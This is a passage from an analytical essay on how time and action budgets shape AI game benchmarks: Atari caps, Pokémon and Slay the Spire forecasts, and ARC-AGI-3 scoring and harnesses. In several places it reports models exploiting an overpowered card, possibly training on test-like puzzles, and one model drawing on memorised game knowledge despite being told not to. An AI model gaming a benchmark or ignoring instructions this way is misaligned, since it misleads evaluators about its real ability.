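Atlantis shows how the cap on a test game can decide who wins. The player defends a city against attacking ships, and a well-trained agent never loses, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. Suppose an agent scores 30,000 points a minute:

| Longest test game | Agent's score | Against the tester's 29,028 | Against the record of 10,604,840 |
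|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 150,000 | Wins | Loses |
| 30 minutes | 900,000 | Wins | Loses |
| No limit | Keeps growing | Wins | Wins after about 5.9 hours |

The agent plays equally well in all three rows. Its scoring rate is invented, but whether it beats the record in each row doesn't depend on that rate. Toromanoff and colleagues mention a published Atlantis score of 2,311,815 and consider it impossible to reach in 30 minutes. Even an agent that scored that many points every 30 minutes would need more than two and a quarter hours to beat the record.

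The cap also affects comparisons with the tester, whose games lasted at most five minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues found that most recent papers let agents play for 30 minutes. In a game like Atlantis, this gives the agent up to six times as long as the tester to score points. The cap can also hide differences between agents. Three leading agents had almost identical scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all three were still playing when time ran out.

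Toromanoff and colleagues recommend removing the cap because people needed several hours to set many of the records. They still stopped games after 100 hours, or after five minutes without any reward, because a bug in the emulator can leave an agent stuck in Battle Zone forever.

Removing the cap creates a different problem because it rewards endurance. Three of Rainbow-IQN's four wins were in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, where it was still scoring after 100 hours. People have to sleep, so these wins don't show that the agent plays better than the record holder minute for minute. The fourth win, in Up 'n Down, is more informative because the agent's games ended on their own and it averaged 110,908 points against a record of 82,840.

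### Whether to keep the old reference

The main reason to keep the tester's scores is that a new reference would make it hard to compare new agents with a decade of published results. The drop from 41 years to 75 days, for example, is meaningful only because both agents had the same target. Badia and colleagues accept that the scores may understate what people can do, but defend them as a measure of "reasonable performance". Even a modest standard can identify an agent that learns nothing in Venture but has a high average across all the games.

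World records are also awkward to use. People keep breaking them, so a forecasting question would have to name a date. Toromanoff and colleagues took theirs from a website on 25 July 2019 and had to estimate several from other measures, such as the distance driven in Enduro. The records don't include practice times, so they can't be used to set a learning budget, as the tester's scores can.

The old reference is weakest as evidence of superhuman play, because an agent can outscore the tester in all 57 games and still be far below a good player in many of them. For this reason, *GDI* (2021) proposes scoring agents against world records, with each game capped at 200% of the record, and treats an average above 100% as reaching the highest human level. Even with the cap, that average would be too lenient, because an agent that scored 200% in 29 games and 0% in the other 28 would average 102%.

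The tester's scores are a good enough benchmark for a claim about breadth, if the agent meets them in every game and plays under the same five-minute cap. For a claim about mastery, the benchmark has to be the record score in each game.

*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that a superhuman agent should beat people in learning efficiency as well as final performance. MEME would fail this test on efficiency alone, because in its slowest game it needed about 900 times as much practice as the tester. To apply the same test against world records, researchers would first have to find out how long the record holders had practised.

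## Commercial video games learned by general models

Agents like MEME begin each Atari game with an untrained network. A general model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra has already been trained on much of the web, so it starts with general knowledge, such as what a door is, and possibly knowledge of the game itself. Forecasts about these models concern whether one can learn a game about as fast as a person would, without having been trained to play it.

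In a published conversation about AI timelines, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra described a test in which a system learns to play platform games and point-and-click adventures, then gets a first-person shooter, a type of game it has never seen. She asked how people would react if it became decent at the shooter after "a subjective hour of messing around with it". Peter Barnett turned this into a Manifold market, *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game*, with a deadline at the end of 2025.

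Barnett required human-level play after an hour in the new game. The AI needs to do this in only one new type of game, and it may have trained on other games or on none. If the result is unclear, he asks three people who know the game and goes with the majority. He didn't specify how experienced the human should be, though a person who has also had only one hour is a much weaker opponent than an experienced player. He also didn't specify how to measure the hour. The word "subjective" suggests the AI's own experience, while "an hour in the new game" suggests the game's clock.

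The price was 39% on 16 April 2025 and 26% on 12 July, as Manifold recorded it. Most of that fall is what we should expect as a deadline gets closer. If success was equally likely on every remaining day, a 39% chance over 259 days shrinks to

1 − 0.61^(172/259) ≈ 28%

over the last 172 days. Traders therefore learned little about AI from those three months, or at least little that moved the price. No record of how Barnett settled the market has turned up.

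Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, limits the rate of learning instead. His Manifold market, *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games*, compares an AI with an amateur when neither has practised, and allows the AI to improve up to about ten times more slowly. In April 2026, traders gave an AI a 47% chance of meeting this standard. Julian Togelius, who studies AI in games, and his colleagues want a much broader test. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, a model would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store in roughly the time a human takes, without having trained on any of them.

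### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra published ten forecasts about particular tasks on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Two were about playing games:

- She gave about 80% to an AI playing Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. The model could have no special training for the game. Its harness, the software that shows it the game and carries out its moves, could give no more help than the one in Claude Plays Pokémon, a public stream of Anthropic's models playing Pokémon Red.
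- She gave about 20% to an AI winning Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player. In this card game, the player builds a deck during each run and starts over after a defeat. The model could not have trained on guides, but would get "some time to learn the game just as the human would".

Neither forecast had a time limit in hours. When Cotra scored them in August on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she restated the Slay the Spire target as the win rate of a top player after 50 hours, allowing the AI comparable practice. The new target is easier to check and probably easier to meet, since top players have usually played for much longer than 50 hours.

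She judged that an AI had already met the Pokémon target and that none had met the Slay the Spire one.

### Two Pokémon games

Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* attributes this more to better vision than to a leap in intelligence. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had reached Victory Road, a cave near the end, in about 30,000 steps. It then spent months stuck there because it didn't recognise the floor switches that the player has to push boulders onto.

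Cotra gives about 112,000 steps over several months for the Opus 4.7 run. That looks like a mix-up, because *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* gives the same number of steps, also over several months, for Opus 4.5's struggle with a single building. Step counts are also a poor way to compare the models. The developer let Opus 4.7 queue more button presses per step, and one viewer suspected that it needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

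Anthropic announced the second success in June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, using only screenshots. Anthropic did not say how many hours, steps or attempts it took. Cotra writes that it took about 50 hours "of gameplay", then treats that figure as wall-clock time.

In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze describes a partial replication that used a minimal harness and stopped after 2,000 turns, or 6 hours and 45 minutes. Fable won the first of the game's eight badges on turn 1,785, after about six hours. At that pace, all eight would take about 48 hours, so Cotra's figure is plausible as wall-clock time. This is a loose check, because later parts of the game can take much longer.

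The game's own clock advanced by only about 19 minutes during those 2,000 turns, which took nearly seven hours. The emulator probably stopped between moves, although qingze writes that the game never paused while Fable was thinking. The instructions to the model also state that the game advances only when the model acts. If the emulator did stop, Fable's game time was about one-twentieth of its wall-clock time.

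Whether Fable matched a ten-year-old depends on how much playing time matters. qingze puts a human playthrough at about 25 hours, half the 50 hours Cotra gives for Fable. Cotra considers 50 hours not far from what a child would need, which is reasonable for a forecast that had no time limit. But without a time limit, an earlier model may already have met the target. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* reports that Google's Gemini finished a Pokémon game about two months before Opus 4.7 did, with a harness comparable to Claude's.

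### Pausing while the model thinks

GPT-6 Astra's run through Portal, a first-person puzzle game, also took much longer in real time than in game time. Tom's Hardware reports 3,336 tool calls over about 24 hours of video. Cutting the pauses for thinking leaves about two hours. Each call took 26 seconds on average, and the game was running for about two of those seconds.

| Run | Game time | Wall-clock time | Actions |
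|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, all of Pokémon Red | Not published | Several months, according to Cotra | 112,000 steps, according to Cotra, but doubtful |
| Fable 5, all of FireRed | Unclear | About 50 hours, according to Cotra | Not published |
| Fable 5, start of FireRed | About 19 minutes | 6 hours 45 minutes | 2,000 turns, or about 6,600 button presses |
| GPT-6 Astra, all of Portal | About 2 hours | About 24 hours | 3,336 tool calls |
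| AgenticSTS, one run of Slay the Spire 2 | No running clock | 80 minutes (median) | 67 strategic model calls (median) |

The last row comes from *AgenticSTS* (2026), which describes a Slay the Spire 2 agent built on language models. That game waits for the player, so pausing it changes nothing. Pokémon also waits most of the time. Portal requires the player to time jumps and avoid moving hazards, so pausing before each move removes most of the need for quick reactions.

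A limit on game time therefore gives a large advantage to a model that can stop the game. A two-hour limit on Portal would allow Astra's whole run, including about 22 hours of thinking that a human player with the same limit wouldn't get. A wall-clock limit would instead penalise a slow model in Slay the Spire, where speed has nothing to do with playing well. A forecaster could let the game run in real time, as the VideoGameBench benchmark does. qingze reports that the best models tested on it completed 0.48% of the games, though those models were older than Fable and Astra.

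The Portal run also makes one forecast look too cautious. In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024) was July 2029 for a win on the agent's first run. Astra finished the original Portal almost three years before that date, though Portal 2 is a different game and only 18 people had made a forecast.

### Matching by computation

Cotra thinks that the fairest comparison gives the person and the AI the same amount of computation. She estimates that a child's brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) a second. Over 50 hours, that comes to

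10¹⁵ × 50 × 3,600 = 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

A language model works in tokens, which are short pieces of text or images. At her estimate of 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP a token, the child's 50 hours would pay for

1.8 × 10²⁰ / (4 × 10¹¹) = 4.5 × 10⁸ tokens

or 2,500 tokens every second. A model that uses fewer tokens to reach the same point has learned the game with less computation.

Anthropic hasn't published Fable's token count, but qingze's logs allow a rough check. A typical turn had about 1,070 new input tokens. The average turn cost 3.7 cents, which would buy at most 740 output tokens at $50 per million. That makes at most about 1,800 tokens a turn, so the child's budget covers roughly 250,000 turns. At the pace of the first badge, eight badges would take about 14,000 turns.

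This leaves out another 18,700 tokens of earlier play that the model reused in a typical turn. The provider stores its work on those tokens and charges a tenth of the usual price to reuse it, so they require far less computation than new ones. Counting them in full would cut the budget to about 22,000 turns, which is still enough at that pace but leaves few spare turns for the game's harder sections.

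Both of Cotra's estimates are uncertain. The figure of 10¹⁵ is a guess at what a computer would need to do the brain's work, since brains don't do floating-point arithmetic. It also covers the whole brain, including the parts the child isn't using to play Pokémon. A common rule of thumb for models is two FLOP per token for each parameter in use, so Cotra's figure for the model implies about 200 billion such parameters. Anthropic doesn't disclose the actual number. If one of the two estimates is ten times too favourable to the model, the budget drops from 250,000 turns to 25,000, and Fable might still fit within it. If both are, the budget drops to 2,500 turns, and Fable wouldn't get much past the first badge.

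The larger objection is that this comparison counts only computation during play. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a ten-year-old's brain has done about 3 × 10²³ FLOP since birth, and developers train frontier models with far more than that. Leaving out both totals makes sense for measuring how quickly each can learn something new, but less so if the model's training data included the game's solution.

In January, Cotra had suggested matching budgets by money, letting the AI spend about what a person would earn for the same task. The run by qingze cost $73.50, or about $11 an hour. The Portal run would have cost $571 at list prices, or about $24 per hour of real time and almost $290 per hour of play.

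### Learning without changing the weights

An Atari agent learns when training changes its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine what it does. Fable's weights don't change while it plays, so anything it learns has to be in the text and images it receives with each turn. Researchers call this in-context learning.

In qingze's harness, Fable receives the current screenshot, the recent history and its own notes. After 20 turns, the program replaces the history with a summary that Fable writes, but keeps the notes unchanged. Early in the game, Fable walked into a ledge, found a way around it and noted that the character can cross ledges only downwards. It had no trouble with ledges after that. Bad notes also persist. A smaller model noted that all movement directions fail, and trusted that note over the screen for more than 1,800 turns.

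Cotra cares about games mainly because they show whether an agent can try things out and improve over several hours. Finishing Pokémon once is weak evidence of this ability, since a model that is competent from the start can finish a long game without improving. A better test is to have the model play the same game repeatedly and check whether its results improve.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested models on Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, wanted a game that was obscure enough to be unfamiliar, long enough to need strategy, and playable as text so that poor vision couldn't explain a bad result. The models received the rules and a list of cards, then played the opening section 10 or 30 times. A person takes two to four hours per playthrough, so 30 playthroughs correspond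 to 60 to 120 hours of human practice.

The models started fairly well. Epoch AI guesses that a new human player would complete between 0 and 8 of the 21 objectives, and it expects the models to beat many inexperienced players on a first attempt. An experienced player completed 20. But GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve with practice. They kept using the same few decks, although 80% of their playthroughs were purely for learning. A written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

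These general models were ahead of many beginners in the first few hours, but people gained more from practice. A longer time budget had the opposite effect on Atari, where practice let untrained agents catch up with people.

That result may already be out of date. In an October 2026 update, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. The model may have learned from experience that the card was strong, but it could also have worked this out by reading the card list before playing. Only scores from successive playthroughs could show which happened. Anthropic has also reported that file-based memory improved Fable's results in the first Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's, but it did not give the scores.

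### Games the model has read about

qingze's logs show how guides can spoil such a test. On turn 78, Fable wrote in its notes that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop and deliver it. The game didn't hand over that item for another 141 turns. Later it recognised a minor opponent from his opening line and tried to recall his team. The screen was in Chinese, yet Fable's notes used the English names of towns and characters. qingze had explicitly told it not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon games.

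qingze also ran Fable in the same harness on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal, which the model seemed to remember only in outline. Over 763 turns and three fresh starts, Fable never got across Route 29, an early stretch of the game. In FireRed, it had visited two towns and delivered the parcel by turn 278. There was only one FireRed run and one failed Crystal session, so some of the difference could be luck or the layout of the route. The parcel is better evidence of memory, because its name can't have come from the screen.

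Cotra's Pokémon forecast didn't exclude prior knowledge, so Fable's run can still count towards it, but the run is poor evidence of how a model would do on an unfamiliar game. A fair comparison with children would need children who had read a guide. qingze suggests testing models on a redrawn Pokémon map, where remembering the original would mislead them.

### Slay the Spire 2 so far

Cotra chose the sequel because there was probably much more to memorise about the first game. The blogger ndwang began testing Claude soon after the sequel's release for the same reason (*Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*). *AgenticSTS* adds that random cards, rewards and maps prevent a model from repeating a winning sequence. But players have since published guides and databases, and newer models may have trained on them. Cotra had planned for this in January by allowing a switch to a similarly complicated game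 released later.

The evidence in August came from the AgenticSTS agents, which won 6 of 10 runs at Ascension 0, the easiest difficulty, and none of 21 at Ascension 2. Their harness was built specifically for the game, which Cotra's conditions don't allow. She noted that the agents had probably practiced less than the human in her forecast, but doubted that more practice would have made them as good as a top player. At 80 minutes a run, 50 hours would be about 37 runs.

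Progress since then has been fast. In October, Epoch AI reported that frontier models win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting of Slay the Spire and its sequel, and up to 20% at the hardest. *AlphaDefect* (2026) reports that human players won between 14.8% and 19.9% of the runs they uploaded at Ascension 10, the sequel's hardest setting, depending on the character. If Epoch AI's 20% holds for the sequel, the best models now win about as often as the players who uploaded runs.

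Top players are far better. Among players with at least 20 uploaded runs at that level, between 0.9% and 5.1% win at least 80% of the time. Those figures don't show how long anyone had played, so they can't resolve a forecast about a top player's first 50 hours. That would require recording strong players from their first run.

*AlphaDefect* describes its agent, which was trained specially for the game, as expert-level. Other specially trained agents have won less often at Ascension 10, though on earlier versions of the game. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) reports agents that win about 8% of runs. Spire Mentor, which simulates 8,000 possible continuations before each combat decision, won 14% in its developer's tests and 8.8% in an independent one.

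A separate Manifold market, *LLM agent is able to reliably beat Slay the Spire 2*, sets a lower standard, requiring three wins in a row at Ascension 0 by the end of 2027. Traders gave this a 42% chance in May 2026. The market's creator wants an agent to have more than a 75% chance of such a streak within two or three hours. An agent that wins 90% of its runs has a 73% chance (0.9³) of winning three given runs, which would take four hours at 80 minutes each.

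One commenter pointed out that an agent that wins only 10% of its runs would eventually get a streak if it kept playing. On average it would need about 1,110 runs, which would take one copy two months of continuous play, or 62 copies about a day. The creator has reserved the right to add rules against this.

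## ARC-AGI-3 and the counting of actions

Pokémon and Portal are awkward tests of fast learning, because models' training data describes both games and because a harness can pause the game while the model thinks. ARC-AGI-3 largely avoids both problems. It consists of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, wrote from scratch and released in March 2026. The games advance only when the player acts, and the time budget is measured in actions instead of minutes.

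*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, sets a time-limited target. An AI beats the benchmark if it needs no more actions than people do, on average, in private games it is seeing for the first time. The count starts with the first move, so it combines the actions a player uses to learn how a game works (the learning budget) with those it uses to win (the working budget).

### A game without instructions

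The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the controls include up to five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which object they control or what counts as winning.

The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine its rules with new ones. In one game, tu93, the player finds a way through a kind of maze and later has to deal with guards and moving patrols. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, so players need only basic ideas, for example that objects persist and can block each other.

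The foundation published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different.

### The human testers

The foundation tested 486 members of the public, not selected for any special skill, in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they beat. The organisers asked participants to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and made them stop after 30. Participants tried about nine games per session, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. They had one attempt at each game but could restart the current level.

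About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them beat every level. This is what it means by saying humans can solve 100% of the games. Most attempts failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145, or 42%, ended in a complete win. All ten players beat r11l, but only two of 14 beat bp35.

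ARC Prize sets the baseline for a level by ranking the people who completed it from fewest actions to most and taking the middle person's count. With an even number of people, it uses the higher of the two middle counts, so the baseline is the third-lowest count when four people finish. Because people who didn't finish the level are excluded, the baseline describes a typical successful player, and it can come from a different person on each level.

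### From actions to a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent completes it in *a* actions, then

level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

An agent that doesn't complete a level gets 0 for it. The technical paper's text gives 115% as the maximum level score, but its printed equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, squares before applying the cap, consistent with the text.

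Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions:

| Agent's actions | (*h*/*a*)² | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.00 | 115% |
| 19 | 1.11 | 111% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 30 | 0.44 | 44% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4% |
| More than 100 | – | 0%, because the run has ended |

The score for a whole game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. If the agent completes *k* of *n* levels,

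game score = min((1 + … + *k*) / (1 + … + *n*), (1×*S*₁ + … + *n*×*S*ₙ) / (1 + … + *n*))

where *S*₁ to *S*ₙ are the level scores. The first term stops an agent from making up for missing levels by being very efficient on the others. In a six-level game, an agent that completes the first five levels can get at most 15/21, or 71%. The total score is the average over all games.

The last row of the table reflects a cut-off that the foundation introduced to save money. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible because finishing a level that late would earn less than 4% for that level. But an agent stopped on level 2 of a six-level game also loses its chance at levels 3 to 6, which carry 18/21 of the weight.

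### What changed in April 2026

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at the launch in March, the baseline was the second-best of ten players and an agent could score at most 100% on a level. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline changed to the median player and the cap rose to 115% on 14 April.

The foundation gave two reasons. First, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, and a baseline set by one of the best players made that luck matter too much. Second, a player could easily beat the baseline on all but one level and still score below 100%.

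The higher cap lets an agent offset a poor score on one level with high scores on others. An agent that easily beats the baseline on the first five levels of a six-level game but needs twice as many actions as the baseline on the last would score (15 + 6 × 0.25)/21, or 79%, with a 100% cap. With a 115% cap, it would score (1.15 × 15 + 6 × 0.25)/21, or 89%. Under the 115% cap, it could use about 26% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still get a perfect score. ARC Prize writes that a score of 100% means at least median human efficiency on every level, but this isn't necessarily true under the new cap.

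The technical paper's 20 April revision raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.25% to 0.50%, the highest among the models tested at release. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had led in March, rose from 0.37% to 0.40%. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. The new rules' easier baseline and higher cap can only raise scores, so something else must also have changed.

### Six months from 0.5% to 62.7%

The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for the first and 0.18% for the second. Then scores rose quickly:

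| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50%, as rescored in April |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

In July, when the best score was 7.8%, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued. Astra saturated it about two months later with the provider's harness, but scored less than two-thirds of the maximum on the standard harness.

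The official score has almost no room to rise above 99.9%, and runs with the same score can differ in efficiency, so *VISTA*, from October, also reports total actions. *Schema* (2026) tests its agent on the 25 public games, since the foundation doesn't release the others for general academic use. Results on the public games can't be added to the table above, because the foundation refuses to list them on its official leaderboard and has released a program that scores 100% on these games by replaying human solutions.

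### What the harness lets a model remember

As in Pokémon, what a model can learn from play depends on what the harness sends it with each move. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness showed GPT-5.6 Sol its past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most about 42 screens.

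OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and "compaction" summarises earlier history, which the official harness would delete. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unfair to Opus 5 because its score comes from the harder semi-private games, where Sol scored only 7.8% with the official harness.

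Chollet replied that a harness built for the benchmark is not allowed, but general settings available to every customer are fair. Using different settings for different companies makes models harder to compare, which he accepted as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

The foundation then tested Astra in both ways. Its Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost on the semi-private games for each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks. Costs are rounded to the nearest $100:

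| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

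With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. Its main difficulty under the Standard harness was therefore probably retaining what it had learned. Both harnesses count actions the same way, but an agent that forgets has to use some of its actions to relearn things.

Astra's 62.7% is the score to use when comparing it with other models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

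The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because it lets Astra keep its thoughts between moves, as people do. The foundation argues that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it. But a model's result on that harness also depends on how well it writes notes to itself, which the human testers never had to do.

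Before the launch, a team at Duke University built a harness for these games around Opus 4.6, using three of the public ones. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35. This difference was the foundation's main evidence that such a harness mostly adds its designers' insight into particular games. A later harness from Nvidia worked more generally. According to TNW, Opus 5 scored 30.2% without it and completed every level with it.

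### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level. Both figures come from the run that scored 98.6%, not the one that scored 99.9%.

The baseline is the median successful player, so a typical successful player beats it on roughly half of the levels. Astra's result is therefore well above ordinary human efficiency. The score understates it, because a level earns 115% whether the player uses 7% or 50% fewer actions than the baseline.

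Frontier models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people once they understand it. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize staff had instead expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even an AI that could solve a game might need far more exploration. They still see that pattern in systems that try moves by brute force.

Astra's notes show how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to plan a series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Fable also learned within a run when it took notes on ledges in Pokémon, but Astra used its notes to plan whole solutions.

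The comparison with people has a weakness that favours Astra. The testers had a 20-minute limit and were paid for winning games, but not for using fewer actions. Trying a key is often quicker than working out what it might do, so some of them probably used more actions than they needed. Astra didn't know how it would be scored either, but it had no such limit to make it hurry.

### Thinking time, computation and money

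ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions, one of the four things a budget can count. The foundation acknowledges that data, time, computation and risk are all resources, and chose actions as a single measure for all of them. Actions measure experience and risk reasonably well, since a player who makes fewer moves has seen less of the game and had fewer chances to lose.

Action counts reveal little about how much an agent thinks. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that neither reasoning time nor programs running on the agent's side reduce the score. An agent can therefore build a simulation of the game and try thousands of moves in it without lowering its score, much as the world-model agents on Atari 100k practise inside their learned models of a game. The foundation also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets it write and run code. For tu93, Astra wrote one program to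 solve the maze, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so the foundation attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

Astra also had no limit on real time comparable to the testers' 20 minutes. Since April, the public toolkit has closed a scorecard after 24 hours, far too long to work as a human time limit. On the cases that both harnesses solved, runs with the Provider Adapter took less than a third as long as Standard runs, but we can't tell from that ratio whether Astra would have beaten a typical game in the roughly eight minutes that successful people needed.

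More reasoning can reduce the total cost. With the Provider Adapter, the run with no reasoning effort cost about $23,500 and the run with maximum effort about $17,300, probably because a model that reasons more wastes fewer moves, and each move requires another paid request.

The 99.9% run cost an average of about $342 per game over the 55 semi-private games, and the 62.7% run cost about $475. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human attempt at $12.78, which is the $115 session fee divided by nine games. By this measure, Astra's better run cost about 27 times as much per game as a human attempt.

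That comparison favors people too much, because they lost most of the games they tried. If they win 42% of attempts, as on the public games, a win costs about $30 in fees plus the $5 bonus. Astra won nearly every game, so its cost per win is close to its cost per game, and the ratio falls to about ten. People would probably win fewer of the harder semi-private games, which would reduce the ratio further.

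The foundation also gives a much lower estimate of the human cost, based on energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour a 90-minute session costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents a game. The foundation considers this figure more comparable to an AI's cost. But OpenAI's price presumably also covers chips, buildings and staff, so a fair comparison would require knowing how much electricity Astra used.

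### Objections to the score

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games while AI solved less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would produce a striking gap. One complaint is about the human side. The 100% describes successful players only, and momom2 estimates that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. OpenAI arrives at 48% for the average tester on the public games. Both estimates fit the 42% rate of complete wins much better than Alberto's statement that humans reliably score over 90%.

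If the average tester scores about 48% on the public games and less on the harder private ones, Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness was already above the average tester. It was below human level only if that means matching a successful player on every game level.

momom2 also objects that squaring makes every result below human level look worse. It does, but it can't explain the scores at release. The foundation stops agents at five times the baseline, so removing the square could multiply a level's score by five at most, and the 0.50% for Opus 4.6 would have become no more than 2.5%. Equal weights for all levels would have raised it somewhat further, but the model would still have been far behind the testers. The objection that the cap hides superhuman play is stronger, and Astra's results bear it out.

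Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford criticise the way OpenAI reported Astra's results more generally, calling it "benchmaxxing", or repeating tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. The 99.9% is the best of six runs with the Provider Adapter, but the six average 98.3%, so picking the best one made little difference, far less than the choice of harness did.

A harder problem is that a model may have practiced on similar puzzles before the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less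 familiar way. Ning says these results are consistent with training on the same type of game, though his test can't show what Anthropic used.

The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out even later. Practice on similar games doesn't add to the action count, which begins only when the model starts the test game. People have also played other games before, so this doesn't invalidate the comparison, but it limits the conclusion to new games of a familiar kind.

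### Why the foundation doesn't call it general intelligence

The ARC Prize Foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. In April, it presented the human data as proof that no such system existed. Five months later, Astra was more efficient than the people in that data by the foundation's own measure, but the foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

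The two positions are compatible. A system that learns simple games much less efficiently than people clearly lacks the general ability, but a system could learn them efficiently and still fail at other skills. The foundation had also said at the launch that a saturated benchmark would not prove general intelligence.

Its main reason is that the games are narrow. They share one format, the same action always has the same effect in the same situation, and each level has a fixed goal. Many human skills involve chance, other people or goals that nobody has defined. The foundation is now considering how its next benchmark could test AI systems for open-ended innovation and the ability to improve themselves.

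## Olympiad problems and research engineering against the clock

In ARC-AGI-3, one count of actions covers both learning a game and winning it. A mathematical olympiad limits only the time spent solving the problems (a working budget), and contestants can prepare for as many years as they like. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), for contestants under 20, has two sessions of four and a half hours with three problems each. Contestants write full proofs, each worth up to 7 points, so the maximum score is 42.

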